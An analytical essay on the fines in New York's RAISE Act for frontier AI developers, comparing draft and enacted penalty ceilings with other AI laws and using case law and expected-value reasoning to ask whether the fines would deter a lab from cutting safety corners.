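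In *The People of the State of New York v. Nelson E. Spencer*, the state sued over fake cider vinegar under a law that set a $100 penalty "for each violation". Inspectors had sampled fifteen barrels from two lots. Gray (1911) wrote for the court that adulterating the vinegar was only two violations, one for each lot. But the law also required an honest brand on "each" barrel, so every false brand was a separate violation and the company owed all fifteen penalties. Gray also recalled a case in which the court had allowed a single penalty because the statute punished "any" refusal to show a shareholder the company's books, not "each and every" refusal.

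The June text sets its higher maximum fine for "any subsequent violation", so these cases would have helped a developer resist a fine for every day or every customer. In Section 882 of New York's *General Business Law*, which the RAISE Act amended, the legislature made each item sold and each day of a continuing violation count separately. Another state penalty clause, on the New York State Senate's website, sets a higher fine for "each violation thereafter" and caps the total at $1,000. The June text has no such wording and no cap on the total.

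Even a daily fine may add up to little if a duty is due only once a year. In *People v. Long Island Railroad*, the railroad faced a statutory fine of $100 "for each day" it continued a violation, but the court found that at most one day could count because the railroad had until the end of the calendar year to comply. By the same reasoning, a lab could not have violated the duty to review its safety plan annually until the year was over.

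A more recent case suggests that, to count violations, a court would have looked at what each duty applies to. UPS had agreed in a settlement with New York to audit any customer it had reason to suspect of shipping cigarettes to consumers, and to pay $1,000 for "each and every violation". It failed to audit twenty such customers, but the trial judge counted 80,468 packages and set a penalty of about $80.5 million. The Second Circuit (2019), the federal appeals court whose territory includes New York, reduced this to $20,000 because the duty was to audit customers, not packages, and each failure was a single violation that continued until UPS did the audit.

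The court was interpreting a contract, but its reasoning fits the June text well. Most of the duties in section 1421 concern a particular frontier model, so a lab that deployed two models without safeguards would probably have committed two violations, no matter how long it sold them. The reporting duty covers "each safety incident", so each unreported incident would very likely have counted separately.

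It is less clear whether one release could violate three duties at once. Gray treated adulteration and false branding as different offenses, which favors the Attorney General. In the UPS case, however, the trial judge also imposed a penalty of about $78 million under each of two cigarette laws, and the Second Circuit canceled one because both punished largely the same conduct. A judge might likewise have hesitated to fine a lab three times for one release.

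The word "subsequent" is also ambiguous. It could mean any violation that came after another, or only one committed after a court had found the first. One of the cigarette laws had a similar scale, with maximum penalties of $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones within a year. In a single lawsuit, the trial judge treated every package after the first as a later violation. That supports the first meaning, but only weakly, because the appeals court did not have to decide the point and the federal law was worded differently. The second meaning fits the reasoning in *Griffin* better, since a lab that had lost once in court would have had a chance to stop.

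### The March print's percentages

The New York State Senate's March version of the bill capped the fine for a first violation at 5% of the total compute cost of all the developer's frontier models, and the fine for a later violation at 15%. For a developer whose compute cost totaled $200 million, these caps would be $10 million and $30 million, the same as in the June text. At $1 billion, they would be $50 million and $150 million.

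The change to fixed amounts therefore helped the biggest developers and hurt the smallest ones the act covered. A company that had just passed $100 million faced maximum fines of about $5 million and $15 million under the March version, and twice as much under the June version. AEI, a think tank critical of the bill, wrote that firms could face $5 million to $15 million under the percentages. Those figures are right only for a developer at the threshold, and they are maximums, although AEI wrote that penalties "start at" 5%.

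The percentages applied to total compute spending "as reported by the large developer", so a company could have lowered its maximum fine by understating its spending. Once the legislature dropped the annual report of compute costs, there was no reported total on which to base the fines. That may be why it switched to fixed amounts, though a court could have worked out the total from evidence.

The March print capped fines at a percentage of a developer's cumulative training spending, so each new frontier model would have raised the cap. Under the June text, a developer could have spent ten times as much on training and still faced the same $10 million cap.

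### Fines in other AI laws

California's vetoed SB 1047 also used percentages, capping fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one. It would have allowed these fines only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The June text had no such condition, so New York could have fined a developer for a missing document.

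SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster.

The European Union's AI Act has by far the highest ceiling for a large company. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million. A developer with no revenue could still owe €15 million, which is more than New York's ceiling for a first violation.

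### Would a lab have gained more than it risked?

In Bores's view, developers need a reason not to cut corners. He told Transformer that the law would be a "countervailing force" to the strong incentive to take shortcuts on safety. The size of that force depends on the fine and on the chance of having to pay it. If a company cares only about money, a fine deters a violation when

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the company pays, F is the amount and G is what it gains by breaking the rule.

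Whether a fine deters a violation depends on how it compares with the extra profit from that violation. Fines are often compared with total revenue instead, which exaggerates the temptation because not all of a company's revenue would come from breaking the act. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $10 million in about nine hours and $30 million in about 26. Meta, which reported revenue of about $164.5 billion for 2024, took in $10 million every 32 minutes.

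The lab in the example released its model 25 days early. Suppose it has $10 billion in yearly revenue, the new model adds 5% to that, and half of the added revenue is profit. The model then earns $250 million a year in profit, or about $17 million in 25 days. Even if the lab were certain to pay the full $10 million fine, it would gain about $7 million by releasing early. If the chance of paying is one in four, the expected fine is $2.5 million, and the fine would have to exceed $68 million to make the early release unprofitable.

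The table shows the maximum fine this lab would face under each law, assuming that it has spent $1 billion on computing for all its frontier models, including $400 million for this one, and that the same conduct would violate every law.

| Law | Ceiling for a first violation | Ceiling for a later violation | Expected first fine at a one-in-four chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| March print | $50 million | $150 million | $12.5 million |
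| June text | $10 million | $30 million | $2.5 million |
| SB 1047 | $40 million | $120 million | $10 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | $300 million | $75 million |
| Amended act | $1 million | $3 million | $250,000 |

Only the European fine exceeds the $17 million gain, even though the table assumes the maximum fine under every law. If a court counted three violations and treated two of them as subsequent, the maximum under the June text would be $70 million and the expected fine $17.5 million, about equal to the gain. Whether the fines could have deterred this release therefore depends on how a court would count violations, which the legislature left open.

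The fines would have worked much better for duties that are cheap to meet. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety plan, so a company without one would almost certainly be caught, and writing one costs far less than the $10 million maximum fine for a first violation. For a precaution such as the $5 million filter in the earlier illustration, that fine would outweigh the cost only if the chance of paying it were above one in two. An incident report costs almost nothing to write, but it might lead the Attorney General to investigate, and a lab might risk a fine to avoid that.

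### Costs beyond the fine

A lab considering an early release would have risked more than the fine. A court order to withdraw the model could have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. If the lab had misled customers about its testing, the consumer law's $5,000 fines might also have applied. For a lab with a million customers in New York, the theoretical maximum would be $5 billion, but the total would be $500,000 at the 50 cents per sale that the state sought from Network Associates. The lab could not have known where in that range its penalty would fall.

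Reputational damage is harder to estimate. If a court found that a lab's model could help someone make a pathogen, banks and hospitals might avoid buying from the lab, and some of its researchers might leave. A lab that sold mainly to individual users might lose little, since most of them would never read the judgment.

Company law also discourages executives from breaking a law because the profit would exceed the fine. Many large American AI companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have held that directors may not knowingly cause a company to break the law, even if doing so is profitable. Shareholders could have sued directors who approved the early release because of the calculation above. The threat of a lawsuit would have mattered most for a clear duty, such as publishing a plan, because directors who broke a vaguer one could have said they thought the risk was reasonable.

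The act might also have reduced the gain from an early release. Bores argued in an opinion article, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, that a company feels pressure to skip safety steps when its competitors skip them and reach the market first. Part of the $17 million in the example may be business that the lab would otherwise lose to a rival. If the lab expected its rivals to finish their tests, it would risk losing less business by finishing its own. A modest fine might then have been enough to deter violations, as long as most companies believed that the others would comply. But the first company to cheat could still have taken customers from the rest.

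The UPS case shows that companies do not always make such calculations carefully. One estimate in the case put UPS's profits from the customers at issue at $475,000 over about five years. After the appeal, UPS still owed $78.8 million in penalties and $18.8 million in unpaid taxes. It had risked far more than it stood to gain, apparently because few people in the company took the settlement seriously. The trial judge wanted a penalty large enough to get the attention of top executives. The Second Circuit thought this reasoning was flawed, because UPS had begun to improve in 2013 and was complying by the time the state sued in 2015.

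A $10 million fine might have deterred an AI lab more than the amount alone would, if it also meant a lawsuit and a week of bad headlines for the chief executive to deal with. But a chief executive who had already decided that being first was worth billions would probably not have changed plans.

### Minor violations and enormous harms

Anthropic's Jack Clark also objected that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations", and called this a real risk to smaller companies. Bores replied that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and that it was "scaremongering" to suggest otherwise. He added that the act covered only companies with very large training budgets.

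Clark was right about the maximum fine. The June text allowed up to $10 million for filing an incident report an hour late, the same as for releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic. But Bores was right that a late report was very unlikely to draw such a fine. A judge had to consider severity, and courts that set civil penalties usually also consider the company's good or bad faith, the harm to the public and the company's ability to pay. The Constitution also bans fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offense.

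These protections do not always work at first. UPS escaped nearly all of its $80.5 million audit penalty only by appealing, and a developer might have settled a weak case against it to avoid the expense of an appeal.

Bores's answer about company size was only partly convincing. No ordinary startup could have been fined, but some covered developers were much smaller than others, and the June text had doubled the maximum fines for those just above the $100 million threshold. The legislature could have addressed Clark's objection by setting a lower maximum, perhaps $500,000, for late or incomplete documents and keeping the higher ones for dangerous deployments.

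Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill but thought it too weak, made the opposite complaint. He pointed out that the fine for an incident costing billions of dollars would not grow with the damage. Severity could raise a fine only up to the maximum. For a first violation, that maximum was $10 million, or 1% of the smallest financial loss that counted as critical harm ($1 billion). If 100 people died, a $10 million fine would come to $100,000 per death, less than a hundredth of the $13 million used in the earlier illustration.

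Mowshowitz presumed that after an actual disaster, the fines would be the least of a developer's problems. That is probably true of a rich company, which victims could sue for everything it owned. The argument is weaker for a small lab whose model caused $20 billion in damage, because neither the fine nor the lawsuits could take more than the lab had. A larger fine after the event would not have solved this, so the better remedy is to act before the harm occurs.

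### Why the fines fell to $1 million and $3 million

The amended act cut both ceilings by 90%. Morrison Foerster describes the cut as part of an effort to bring New York closer to California, whose limit is $1 million. This is probably the main reason, since Hochul preferred California's text, but she does not explain the cut in the signing memo that Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces. The memo mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and a new office, but not fines. The firm adds that she reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, which suggests that the $3 million ceiling for later violations was a concession to the legislature.

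Industry lobbying may have contributed. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. No public record links this campaign to the fines in particular.

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 53 minutes. A company with $500 million, the level at which a frontier developer becomes liable to these fines, takes about 18 hours. Neither would delay a valuable release for three weeks to avoid such a fine. The amended act no longer bans dangerous deployments, and its fines mostly enforce duties to publish, report and tell the truth. Those duties cost little to obey, so lower maximum fines weaken deterrence less. The exception is the duty to follow one's own safety framework, because a lab that promised four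 weeks of testing could still save $17 million by stopping after three days.

The rewrite made it easier to add fines together. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* allows up to $3 million "per subsequent violation", where the June text had "any" instead of "per". A developer that hid ten incidents could owe up to $28 million if the court counted the last nine as subsequent. The new section still does not define "subsequent", so the developer could argue that without an earlier judgment it owes no more than $10 million.
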